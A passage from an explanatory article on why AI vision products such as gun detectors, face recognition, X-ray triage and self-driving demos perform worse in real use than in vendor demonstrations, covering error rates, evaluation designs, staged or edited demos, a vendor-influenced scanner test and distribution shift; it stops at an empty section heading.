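# Why AI vision products perform worse in use than in demonstrations, and how to test them before buying

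## What demonstrations, tests and field results measure

AI vision products examine images or video and report whether something of interest appears in them. Schools and stadiums buy them to find guns, police forces to recognise faces, websites to estimate visitors' ages, hospitals to sort X-rays, and carmakers to watch the road. Each product is built around a model, a program that engineers train on many example images instead of writing its rules by hand.

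Buyers often first see an AI vision product in a demonstration, where the presenter chooses the conditions and there is no protocol for counting failures. They pay for field performance, which is how often the product is right, and what happens as a result of its output, in ordinary use at their site. Performance is often worse in the field than in the demonstration, partly because a demonstration, a laboratory test and a month of live use measure different quantities. A product can therefore do well in one and poorly in another.

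Camera products are the main subject. Walk-through scanners and Wi-Fi sensors appear only as labelled comparisons, because vendors sell them for the same job and their purchases are well documented. The Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania has looked at all three. Its safety committee heard a presentation from ZeroEyes, whose software searches images from existing security cameras for guns (TribLive, *Hempfield Area schools awaiting funding for weapons detector upgrades*). In December 2025 the district was about to join a pilot of Wi-AI, which uses Wi-Fi signals to detect concealed weapons (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*). The high school later disabled that sensor because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district also uses OpenGate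 walk-through detectors in its secondary schools and is spending $121,000 on more for its five elementary schools (WPXI, 2026, *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems*).

ZeroEyes's software and the Wi-Fi sensor are both meant to detect weapons, but ZeroEyes states that its software does not detect concealed or holstered ones, which the Wi-Fi sensor is designed to find. A detection rate for one kind of product therefore does not predict the rate for another.

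### One image, from camera to decision

Suppose a camera above a school entrance films a student holding a dark object. An ordinary high-definition frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about two million. As a rule of thumb, ZeroEyes requires the object to fill at least 0.1% of those pixels, in adequate light. That is roughly 2,070 pixels, a patch about 45 pixels square. If a gun is too far away or in deep shadow, a better model may not help.

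The frame then travels to a computer. Compression and noise can alter it on the way, according to the final draft of an international standard on testing biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits (ISO/IEC 2021). The model then computes a score for any region of the frame that might contain a gun. The score is a number, say between 0 and 1, that rises with the region's resemblance to the guns in the training images. It is not necessarily a probability, so a score of 0.8 need not mean that eight in ten regions with that score contain a gun. In face recognition, the score expresses how closely a face resembles a stored picture.

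The product compares the score with a threshold and raises an alert if the score is higher. A frame that scores 0.7 produces an alert if the threshold is 0.6, but not if it is 0.8. In the second case, nobody at the school learns that the model had found a partial resemblance.

A person normally reviews each alert. Omnilert, another vendor, describes the process in *Human foundation of AI gun detection systems*. A reviewer receives still images and a video clip, then either confirms the threat or dismisses the alert. Confirmation can trigger automated notifications to the police and the community. ZeroEyes employs its own analysts for this check and says the time to dispatch can be as little as three to five seconds.

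When a person checks the alerts, a false alarm can be counted either when the model raises an alert or when the person confirms it, and the difference matters to buyers. Omnilert points out that where the vendor's staff do the reviewing, a "false positive" typically means an alert that a reviewer wrongly confirmed. A customer could therefore be told truthfully that false alarms are rare while the analysts dismiss hundreds a day. Unless otherwise stated, the rates below describe the product's output before human review.

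### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Each time a product examines something, one of four things happens. Take an invented test with 1,000 short video clips, 50 of which show a gun:

| | Gun in the clip | No gun in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 45 (correct alerts) | 19 (false alarms) |
| **No alert** | 5 (misses) | 931 (correctly ignored) |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the product flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the product flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 45 of 64, or about 70%. Medical papers call the detection rate "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value".

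Precision combines numbers from both columns, so it falls when guns become rarer among the clips, even if the detection and false alarm rates stay the same. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the product handles correctly, is a poor substitute for any of these figures. It is 97.6% in this example, but a product that never raised an alert would score 95%.

Vendors sometimes publish a number from a single cell of the table. ZeroEyes, for example, reports more than 1,000 verified dispatches for actual weapons at client sites. This is evidence that the system can work in the field, but it counts only correct alerts. A buyer would also need the number of misses to calculate the detection rate and the number of false alarms to calculate precision.

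Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, which ISO/IEC (2021) call the detection error trade-off. Both gun detection vendors accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer guns, and rely on people to filter out the extra alarms.

Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. They studied a product from Annalise.ai, whose staff contributed to the paper. The product can detect 124 findings on a chest X-ray, and each hospital chooses which ones move an X-ray up the reading queue. With 18 findings selected, the product flagged 90.8% of lung cancers and an estimated 10% of X-rays without cancer. With 41 selected, it flagged 97.3% of cancers and 37% of X-rays without cancer. The clinicians settled on 32 findings, with which it flagged 95.9%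 and 21% respectively. The model was the same in all three cases, so a detection rate means very little without the false alarm rate.

### Three kinds of evaluation

The ISO/IEC 19795 biometrics standard distinguishes technology, scenario and operational evaluations. The distinction also applies reasonably well to gun detection and medical images.

A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms offline on a stored collection of samples. The testers know the right answer for each sample, apart from errors in the records, and can repeat the test at little cost. For identity checks, they can also compare every person in the collection with every other (ISO/IEC, 2007). With 1,000 people, that makes nearly a million comparisons between different individuals, enough to detect false matches far rarer than one in a thousand. Britain's National Physical Laboratory reused stored data to evaluate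 a face recognition algorithm from the company Corsight. The Metropolitan Police had collected the data in 2022 for an evaluation of a different supplier's algorithm (NPL, 2026).

An algorithm's accuracy can be a poor forecast of a product's accuracy, because the algorithm is only one part of the product. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* gives an example from PeopleLens, smart glasses that help blind children learn who is around them. The developers combined a face recognition algorithm, which had previously demonstrated accuracy above 90%, with a leading model for locating people in an image. On realistic images, in which people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised 10% of them. Both the images and the system had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

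In a scenario evaluation, a test crew uses the complete system in a prototype or simulated application. The testers control the crew's behaviour, control or record the surroundings, and can measure how fast people get through and how many errors occur. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally tested combinations of camera systems and face-matching systems. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*, the best combination could identify 97% of people in groups of two or four. The main source of errors was the camera, not the face recognition algorithm. A technology evaluation would probably have missed this, because it starts from images that a camera has already captured.

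An operational evaluation measures a system in a specific real setting with the people who actually pass through it. This is the closest of the three to field performance, but testers generally do not know whether each of the system's decisions was correct. ISO/IEC (2012) therefore separates the rate at which a system rejects people, which anyone can measure, from the rate at which it rejects them wrongly, which requires extra observations or controls. At an office door, a refusal could be an error or a correct response to an impostor. The problem is worse for weapons detection, because a missed gun and an unarmed visitor produce the same log entry.

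The conditions a buyer most wants to know about may also not occur during live operation, or may occur too rarely to support a valid statistical conclusion. ISO/IEC give sunlight and humidity as examples of factors that need specific testing. However, an operational evaluation counts failures that more controlled tests often exclude, such as a rejection because someone stood in the wrong place or ignored the instructions.

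Buyers have combined these evaluations. Walt Disney World, which has had biometric technology at its park entrances since 1996, tested new products in four stages: laboratory, technology, scenario and operational, according to the National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010). Two British police forces knew from tests by the US standards agency NIST that their face recognition algorithm performed well, but they commissioned more tests to learn how it performed in operational environments, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

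The ISO/IEC performance standard does not cover people who deliberately try to subvert the system. A vendor's test report can therefore fully conform to the standard without providing any evidence of how the product performs against them.

### What a demonstration, a seeded trial, shadow mode and a pilot add

A buyer is more likely to encounter four other arrangements, which differ in what they can count:

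| Arrangement | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: the presenter chooses the conditions | Whether a success is possible under those conditions | How often the product succeeds or fails |
| Seeded trial: testers place known targets among ordinary traffic | Detection rate and miss rate for those targets at that site | Performance on targets unlike the seeded ones |
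| Shadow mode: the product runs on live input and nobody acts on its output | How often it raises alerts; precision, if someone checks them | Misses, without another source of truth; how staff would respond |
| Pilot: staff use the product for a limited period | Alerts, workload and human response | Misses, unless the pilot includes seeded targets or another check |

A demonstration shows that a product can succeed, but not how often it does. A product that detects seven guns in ten will detect five in a row about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and the presenter can raise those odds by choosing a gun, angle or lighting that makes detection easier.

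Vendors acknowledge part of this. In August 2026 a sales director at Evolv, which makes walk-through weapons scanners rather than cameras, wrote that a product that does well in a controlled demonstration may still "operate very differently" at a crowded entrance. Evolv's *Why a Good Demo Is Not Enough for Real-World Weapons Detection* describes a typical demonstration, in which people often pass through one at a time at a steady pace, and alerts are easy to observe and discuss. At a real entrance, people arrive in groups with backpacks, laptops and water bottles. This is a fair description of the problem, though the admission probably does Evolv little harm, since the article recommends a pilot as the next step towards a purchase.

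In a seeded trial, unlike in live use, the testers know who is carrying a test object or whose face is on the watchlist, so they can count the misses. Tests of live face recognition on British streets have used this design. The seeded people still have to behave like everyone else. ISO/IEC warn that results from a specially instructed test crew are likely to differ from those in ordinary operation.

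Shadow mode comes mainly from medicine, where researchers also call it silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term to mean running the tool in the background while hiding its outputs from decision-makers. The main advantage is that the tool is tested on the site's own images, with their usual mix of cases and picture quality.

In the chest X-ray study, Bramley and colleagues ran the product in shadow mode on 13,802 X-rays requested by general practitioners in Greater Manchester. With the 32 chosen findings, it flagged 21.6% of the X-rays. The researchers did not establish which of these patients had cancer, so this part of the study could not show whether the product missed any cancers. They measured the detection rate on a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, of whom the product flagged 1,229.

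To estimate precision, the researchers assumed that 1% of the 13,802 X-rays showed a detectable cancer, which gave 4.4%, or roughly one cancer for every 23 flagged X-rays. When they varied this assumption from 0.5% to 2%, the estimated false alarm rate changed by only about one percentage point, but by the same arithmetic precision ranges from about 2% to about 9%. The 95.9% detection rate is based on 1,282 cases in which the original X-ray report had described an abnormality, so it does not cover cancers that the human readers had overlooked, which are arguably the ones where a second look would be most useful.

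Shadow mode also cannot show what people will do with the alerts. It cannot directly show whether the product reduces workload or reporting time, as *High Time for Pathology AI* notes of silent deployment. Measuring these effects requires a pilot, in which staff use the product.

Evolv recommends a pilot to find out whether staff can manage alerts at busy periods, how the system fits the daily workflow, and how screening affects the experience of entering the building. A pilot can answer these questions, but Evolv does not list how many weapons the scanner misses among them. An ordinary pilot would not reveal that number, because a visitor whose gun sets off no alert walks in undetected.

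## How demonstrations are selected, scripted and assisted

A presenter can make a product look more accurate than it is without faking any of its output. They can repeat a scene until it works, arrange the scene to suit the product, or have people correct its mistakes out of sight. Even if an outside body runs the test, the vendor may influence what that body tests and publishes. The best-documented cases involve a general-purpose Google model, a Tesla car, Amazon's checkout-free shops and Evolv's walk-through scanner, but a buyer of camera software can encounter any of these practices.

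### Choosing the best take

Suppose a vendor films a scene in which the software must spot a gun as someone draws it, follow the person round a corner, and find the gun again on a second camera. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed in about 34% of takes (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). The vendor needs about three takes on average to get a successful one, and has about a 98.5% chance of getting at least one in ten takes (1 − 0.657¹⁰).

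A clip chosen as the best of ten takes is very weak evidence of quality. A much better product, with 95% success at each step, would complete 86% of takes without an error and would almost certainly produce a flawless one within ten, so a buyer would probably see the same flawless clip from either product. A single take that the vendor had promised in advance to show would be more informative, because the better product is 2.5 times as likely to pass it. With fifty takes, even a product that succeeds at each step only 40% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one flawless run.

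The calculation assumes that the takes are independent, which is often wrong. If the software fails because the corridor is too dark, it will probably keep failing there, and repeating the take won't help much. The presenter would have to change the lighting instead.

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and parking, with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to Electrek (2023), Tesla ran a predetermined route many times so that the car could complete it once without the driver taking over. All the test miles in Tesla's data for 2016 came from the few weeks before the video.

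More details emerged from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2018. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, draws on a transcript of July 2022 testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software. Elluswamy said that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car had crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot during an attempt to show that it could park itself with no driver. Viewers cannot work out a success rate from one clean run without knowing how many attempts and interventions there were.

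### Scripting the scene

Elluswamy also testified that Tesla had used 3D mapping on the route, which ran from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Asked whether the video showed how the system performed in production cars at the time, he answered, "It does not." When Tesla released the video, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that the car drove itself with "no human input at all". Even if nobody touched the controls during the final run, people had chosen and mapped the route beforehand, and a customer driving somewhere new would not have had that help.

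A presenter can make gun detection easier by holding the gun closer to the camera. Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of pixels the gun fills, so a gun that only just meets ZeroEyes's guideline of 0.1% of the frame at ten metres would fill about 0.4% at five. The software would be working as designed, but in an easier scene than most at a school entrance.

Google's video *Hands on with Gemini*, from December 2023, is a more elaborate example. It appeared to show the Gemini model talking with a person and responding to live video. Google confirmed to the BBC that its staff had in fact given the model still frames and typed prompts. BBC News' *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* and Google's own blog post describe how the staff made several of the scenes:

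| Scene | What the video appeared to show | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | The model works out the material after hearing a squeak | Showed a still image, then typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Ball under three cups | The model follows the ball as the cups move | Gave the starting position and two worked examples, then showed still images of another swap |
| Map game | The model invents a guessing game | Typed the rules, with examples of a wrong and a right guess |

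Prompting substantially changed what the model had to do. In Google's blog post *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) shows the model a picture of a closed fist, and the model describes it as a person knocking on a wooden door. It identifies rock, paper, scissors only after Chen shows it all three hand positions together and adds a hint that this is a game. In the cup scene, the worked examples taught the model how to record the ball's position after each swap, which is a much narrower task than following a ball through live video.

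Google's staff also seem to have picked the best interactions and edited them together, according to the trade magazine Assembly, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson.

Google defended the video by saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it had made the video to show the range of Gemini's capabilities and inspire developers. One of its vice presidents called the video "completely real", while acknowledging that Google had shortened parts of it, according to Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023). Google published the blog post at the same time as the video, so careful readers could find out how it had worked, but most viewers probably did not look. The note in the video's description mentioned the faster responses but not the typed prompts. The episode does not show what later Gemini models can do.

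### People who correct the product

A product can also look more accurate because people are correcting it. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what shoppers take, then charges them without a checkout. The technology news site The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 needed human review, when Amazon's target was fewer than 50. Amazon disputed this in 2024, saying that the workers' main job was to label video for training the model, and that they checked only the small minority of visits in which the system could not determine what someone had taken.

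The two accounts may partly describe different years and different kinds of work, and they don't settle how much the system depended on people. The shops were in ordinary use, so this was not a staged demonstration. A shopper who gets a correct receipt has little reason to care whether a person reviewed it, but a retailer considering the system has more, because human review costs money and takes time.

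Suppose a model totals 80% of baskets correctly, and reviewers fix nine in ten of the rest. A visitor would see 98% accuracy. In a small demonstration, one person could check every basket. With 5,000 baskets a day, 1,000 would need correcting, and if the reviewers could not keep up, accuracy would fall towards 80%. The buyer needs to know the accuracy with and without review, and how many cases go to review.

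Human review can be a sensible part of a product. ZeroEyes, for example, openly advertises its analysts. Human review becomes misleading when a buyer attributes the combined result of the software and the reviewers to the software alone.

### A test that the vendor helped to design

An independent test should solve most of these problems because someone other than the vendor sets the conditions and counts the failures, but a vendor can still keep some control, as Evolv's experience with its Express scanner shows. Ferguson (2024), a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects.

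The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanners in a realistic setting, a Columbus Crew soccer match in Ohio in October 2021. Evolv says the scanners stood outside on a cold night and were run by the usual event staff, who received no special briefing. NCS4 chose the three evaluators, all experienced security professionals.

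Much of what the public knows about the test comes from IPVM, a firm that investigates security technology. IPVM accepts no advertising, sponsorship or consulting work from manufacturers, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Evolv Technology and the Limitations of its* (2023). It sells subscriptions instead, and readers need one for reports such as *Evolv Raises Guidance Q3 2022*. Exposing a well-known vendor probably helps sales. IPVM's language can also be harsh, as when it accuses NCS4 of "colluding" with Evolv.

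The main results, however, have support beyond IPVM's own account. The university gave IPVM the full test report by mistake after a public records request. Reporters at the Ohio TV station 10TV then read it and sent a copy to Evolv, which did not dispute its contents, according to 10TV's *Investigation finds next-gen weapons detection systems used by schools, stadiums may miss*.

#### Who paid and who chose the criteria

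Evolv paid for NCS4's test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites a draft agreement that named Evolv as the sponsor. It also cites two people familiar with the costs, who put the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. NCS4 did not disclose the financial relationship in its published report. Evolv told The Capitol Forum that any company that wants NCS4 to study its product has to pay. That reasonably explains the payment, but not the lack of disclosure.

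More troubling, Evolv helped choose the criteria. NCS4 sent it a template in July 2021, and Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later. An NCS4 director then wrote that the list was rather short and suggested that Evolv "showcase anything you find yourself frequenting during demos". Evolv delivered the final version the day before the test.

The evaluators scored each of the 41 functional areas on the final list from 0 to 3. Some areas concerned weapons. Others were much easier to satisfy, such as whether the tablet displayed a red icon when it had a connection problem. According to IPVM, this icon counted as much towards the overall score as knife detection. If all 41 areas had equal weight, a score of 0 instead of 3 for knives would have lowered the average by only 3/41, or about 0.07 points. The knife criterion also set no minimum detection rate, so it was unclear how many misses would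 count as a failure.

NCS4 did not test the scanner with laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, although laptops are a common cause of false alarms in schools. A school could not have learned from the results how often the scanner would stop students carrying laptops.

#### What NCS4 published and what it left out

NCS4 published a 25-page report in March 2022. The full version had 52 pages, and the two gave very different impressions:

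| | Public version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Knives | Part of an average score of 2.7 for eight assessments of metal weapons and components | Score of 1.3; the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs |
| Micro-compact pistols | Part of the same average | The scanner detected 92% |
| Evaluators' advice on disclosure | Absent | "Recommend full transparency to potential customers" |

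The public version's headline figure was an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv's press release cited this as evidence that Express had met the criteria on average, which was true. The 2.7 average for metal weapons was also correct, but it hid a score of 1.3 because the other seven scores must have averaged 2.9.

The 42% figure comes from BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* and corresponds to 10 misses in 24 walk-throughs, too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* gives the matching detection rate of 58%. IPVM gives 53%, which doesn't match a whole number of detections out of 24 and may be an average across knife types. IPVM also reports that the scanner never detected some types. If these misses came from a fixed weakness, someone carrying one of those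 knives would have had a much higher than 42% chance of getting through.

IPVM's Conor Healy believes the evaluators ran the knife test at what was then the second-highest sensitivity setting. A venue that chose a lower setting to reduce false alarms would probably miss more knives.

Evolv saw a draft in December 2021, and one of its executives replied that the results "appear lower than expected". At least 14 drafts followed. An Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". Another edit changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar items would produce false alerts.

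NCS4 told the BBC and IPVM that it had used tracked changes only to collect feedback and had kept control of the original document. It said it had edited no individual ratings and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. The emails partly support this. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, and NCS4 left it in. However, this request seems to conflict with Evolv's later statement that it never asked for changes to the scores.

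NCS4 did remove a different score, a 2.0 for a feature that estimates the effect of changing the sensitivity. It explained that the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately, but in its first draft it had written that they had, and it had listed ratings from all three evaluators.

#### The dispute over secrecy

Evolv's main defence is that publishing detailed results would show attackers how to get weapons past the scanners. It offers the full report to buyers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and one of its executives told 10TV that the company is "transparent with the right people".

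The secrecy has some justification, since even a miss rate for knives in general would tell an attacker that a knife is worth trying, and the BBC itself chose not to name the types that got through. But it also leaves people who have a say in the purchase with a misleading score. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* limits access to "qualified security professionals with direct responsibility for deployment". A school board member who has to vote on the contract may well not qualify, and neither would a parent.

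It is also unclear how consistently Evolv shared the results privately. In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a knife after walking through an Evolv scanner. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that Evolv did not answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools that testing had found problems with large knives. Instead, Evolv pointed to a blog post in which its chief executive wrote that the company communicates all limitations to security professionals.

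Evolv had promoted the NCS4 results as validation from a "fully independent third party", but NCS4 describes its exercises as reports of observation, not "a validation of capabilities". The FTC later challenged Evolv's claim of independence, and the company settled the case in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Evolv also changed a claim that the UK government had tested its scanners, saying the new wording would "better reflect the process taken", according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*.

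In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla's use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The decision concerned product names, not the 2016 video, but both disputes were about whether marketing had led customers to expect more than the product could do.

### What a demonstration can fairly show

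A vendor can legitimately use a demonstration to show that a new product can work before it works reliably. Elluswamy defended the Tesla video on roughly these grounds, testifying that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". If the car completed the route without intervention, the video proved that a Tesla could drive that route after preparation. Musk's claim that "Tesla drives itself" went well beyond this.

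Google has a similar defence. After Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, responded to the criticism, The Decoder (2023) concluded that the model had the underlying capabilities needed for such a use. But a demonstration proves only that what actually took place is possible. Gemini interpreted still images with the help of typed prompts, so the video was not evidence that it could hold a spoken conversation about live footage.

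A demonstration can also show a buyer how a product works. Someone watching gun detection software can see what an alert looks like, what the reviewer receives and what staff must do next. They may notice a practical problem that a table of detection rates would not reveal, such as an alert that appears on a screen nobody will be watching.

Google's blog post does this better than its video. Chen prints the prompts, admits that the model sometimes loses track of the ball when someone swaps two empty cups, and encourages readers to try the swaps in a different order. A camera software vendor can do something similar by letting the buyer bring the test objects, choose where to stand and watch every run, including the failures.

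## Why accuracy changes with the scene

A buyer who brings the test objects and watches every run still learns only how the product performs in that room and light. At an entrance facing the setting sun, the same software may miss guns it found easily at noon, even if nobody is trying to evade it. The usual cause is distribution shift, a difference between the images engineers used to build or test a model and the images it processes in use.

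### How a model picks up accidental features

Engineers train a model by giving it images with known answers and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it makes fewer mistakes. Using any visible feature that helps predict the answer reduces mistakes. The procedure does not distinguish the features that make something a gun from those that often appear with guns in the training images.

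Suppose a vendor hires actors for its gun footage and takes the rest of its clips from ordinary security cameras. An outstretched arm appears in 90% of the gun clips and 5% of the others. A model that flagged every outstretched arm, with or without a gun, would have a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Testing it on more clips from the same sources would give the same figures. The detection rate would be 20% at a school where one in five people with a gun held it with an outstretched arm.

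A real model combines many features, including the shape of the gun, so it would normally lose less accuracy than this. But it can also rely on lighting, background, camera angle or, in medicine, the make of scanner, just as the model in this example relies on the arm.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish covariate shift, in which familiar kinds of object look different, from semantic shift, in which new kinds of object appear. A pistol under a dim street lamp is an example of covariate shift, and a knife is an example of semantic shift for a model that has only learned guns. They argue that training poorly covers objects that are not the main subject of the picture and objects in an unusual form. A gun in security camera footage often fits both descriptions, since it is small, near the edge of the frame and half covered by a hand.

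Ten vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, did notably worse on a test that Lin and colleagues built from such cases. But the researchers chose the images partly because other models handled them badly, so we can infer little from the drop about how often a product would encounter such images.

### Accuracy as an average over conditions

A product's detection rate in use is an average of its detection rates in different conditions, weighted by how often targets appear in each:

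detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Each d is the detection rate in one condition, and each w is the share of targets that appear in that condition. The shares add up to 1. In this invented example, only the shares differ between the vendor's test and the school:

| Condition | Detection rate | Share of guns in the vendor's test | Share of guns at the school in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 95% | 80% | 40% |
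| Indoor lighting | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Dusk or strong backlight | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **90%** | **74%** |

The school would miss 26% of guns instead of 10%, even though the software is identical in both places and the vendor reported its 90% detection rate honestly. The false alarm rate is also a weighted average, but its weights are the shares of non-targets rather than targets. An entrance where hundreds of unarmed students arrive at dusk can therefore produce most of the false alarms, even if a gun is more likely to appear elsewhere.

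If the vendor publishes results for each condition, a buyer can put their own weights into the formula. They will have to guess where a gun would appear, because very few schools have enough past cases to know. Rare conditions may also have too few tests to give a useful result. If only five of the 100 guns in a vendor's test were at dusk and the product detected two of them, the true detection rate at dusk could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The formula can't help with a condition that nobody tested, such as snow. A buyer also can't safely assume that results from one site will hold at nearby sites, since results differed between sites within London when police tested live face recognition there.

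### Two experiments from 2019

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. For years, researchers compared models by the share of its test photographs they sorted correctly into 1,000 categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models would score as well on a new set of photographs.

Researchers built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs, to be as similar as possible to the original ImageNet test set. They took the images from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They also hired workers through the same online marketplace and gave them the original instructions. Across a wide range of models, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. The best model dropped from about 83% to 72%.

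Chance could explain only about one point of the drop, given the size of the test. Researchers' decade of tuning models to the old test images probably doesn't explain the rest, because the newest models had gone through the most tuning but lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

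The remaining explanation was the photographs themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models' scores returned almost exactly to their original level. Apparently, a small difference in how people filter photographs can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten points, even when everything else is closely matched. A gap of a few points between two vendors who used different test images is therefore weak evidence that one product is better. A ranking of products on the same images is more trustworthy, at least if the buyer's own scene is fairly similar to those images.

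Researchers at MIT and IBM deliberately changed the scene much more when they built the ObjectNet dataset. MIT CSAIL's *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models* describes how they paid freelancers to photograph household objects at home. Each freelancer followed instructions in an app on how to turn the object, what angle to shoot from and which room to use. This was meant to avoid familiar scenes, such as plates stacked in a kitchen. The researchers kept 50,000 photos and discarded half of the submissions, partly because some freelancers had tried to improve the pictures, for instance by putting the object on a white background.

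Accuracy fell from as much as 97% on ImageNet to 50–55% on ObjectNet. The 97% probably counts an answer as correct if any of a model's five best guesses is right, since the best first-guess score at the time was about 83%. This makes the fall hard to compare with later results. The researchers also trained the models on half of the ObjectNet photographs and tested them on the other half, but accuracy improved only slightly. They concluded that the models had not learned that objects can be rotated and moved to new places, and doubted that more data alone would fix this.

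### How far the drop has shrunk

Newer models perform much better when the scene changes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for the image model of the same name and several rivals, including one introduced in *Perception Encoder* (2025). Researchers can test such a model by fitting a final step to ImageNet's training photographs, or they can skip the fitting and have the model match each photograph to written category names.

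| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model in the 2019 experiment | 82.9% | 72.2% | – |
| DINOv3, fitted to ImageNet | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| Perception Encoder, fitted to ImageNet | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Perception Encoder, no fitting | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 has shrunk from about 11 percentage points to between 5 and 8. DINOv3 scored 81.4% on the new photographs, while the formula that Recht and colleagues fitted to their 2019 results predicts 77.9% for a model with its ImageNet score. But error rates rose by about 60% for both the 2019 model (from 17.1% to 27.8%) and DINOv3 (from 11.6% to 18.6%). The error rate of Perception Encoder, which was not fitted to ImageNet, rose by about 36%.

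The gap can even disappear on ObjectNet, where Perception Encoder scored higher than on ImageNet without being fitted to ImageNet. But that score covers only the 113 ObjectNet categories shared with ImageNet. On all 313 categories, the model scored 79.0%. Fitting it to ImageNet raised its ImageNet score by about 4 points and lowered its ObjectNet score by 8. This would be expected if the model had learned accidental features of ImageNet's photographs during fitting, although the two tests may also have differed in the list of answers they allowed.

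Models with nearly equal scores on familiar images can also differ much more on unfamiliar ones. In the *DINOv3* comparison, the model AM-RADIO was 0.4 points behind DINOv3 on ImageNet but more than 10 points behind on ObjectNet. The stable ranking that Recht and colleagues found may therefore hold only when the new images differ mildly from the familiar ones.

For vision-language models, too, most benchmarks use the same kinds of images as the training data, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, instead altered the images in 133 ways and ran 11 models whose weights are public. On a test of everyday visual questions, most of the mild changes cost a model one point or less. A few changes did far more damage, and they were not the ones a person would pick out:

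| Change to the image | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Severe darkening | 1.6 points |
| Mild "glass" blur, as if through textured glass | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |

Enlarging or warping the image did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points. None of these tests involved guns or faces, but they suggest that a buyer can't judge by eye which footage will be difficult. For example, resizing the video before it reaches the software might lower accuracy more than filming in a dim corridor.

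The strongest current models still make more mistakes on some unfamiliar pictures, but it is hard to say how much of this is because the pictures are unfamiliar. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these models on computer-drawn puzzles that involved tasks such as counting shapes and tracing paths. Accuracy was lower on an altered set than on the standard puzzles, falling from 86.1% to 74.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, from 82.2% to 71.4% for GPT-6 Astra and from 62.8% to 40.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. However, the altered set included harder puzzles as well as different-looking ones, so much of the drop may reflect difficulty. The researchers also had not trained these three models on the standard set, so those puzzles may have been unfamiliar to them too.

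In the same study, training a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the standard puzzles raised its score on puzzles of that kind by 38 points, from 12.0% to 49.9%. Its score on the altered set rose less than half as much, by 15 points, from 9.1% to 23.9%.

### Military target recognition

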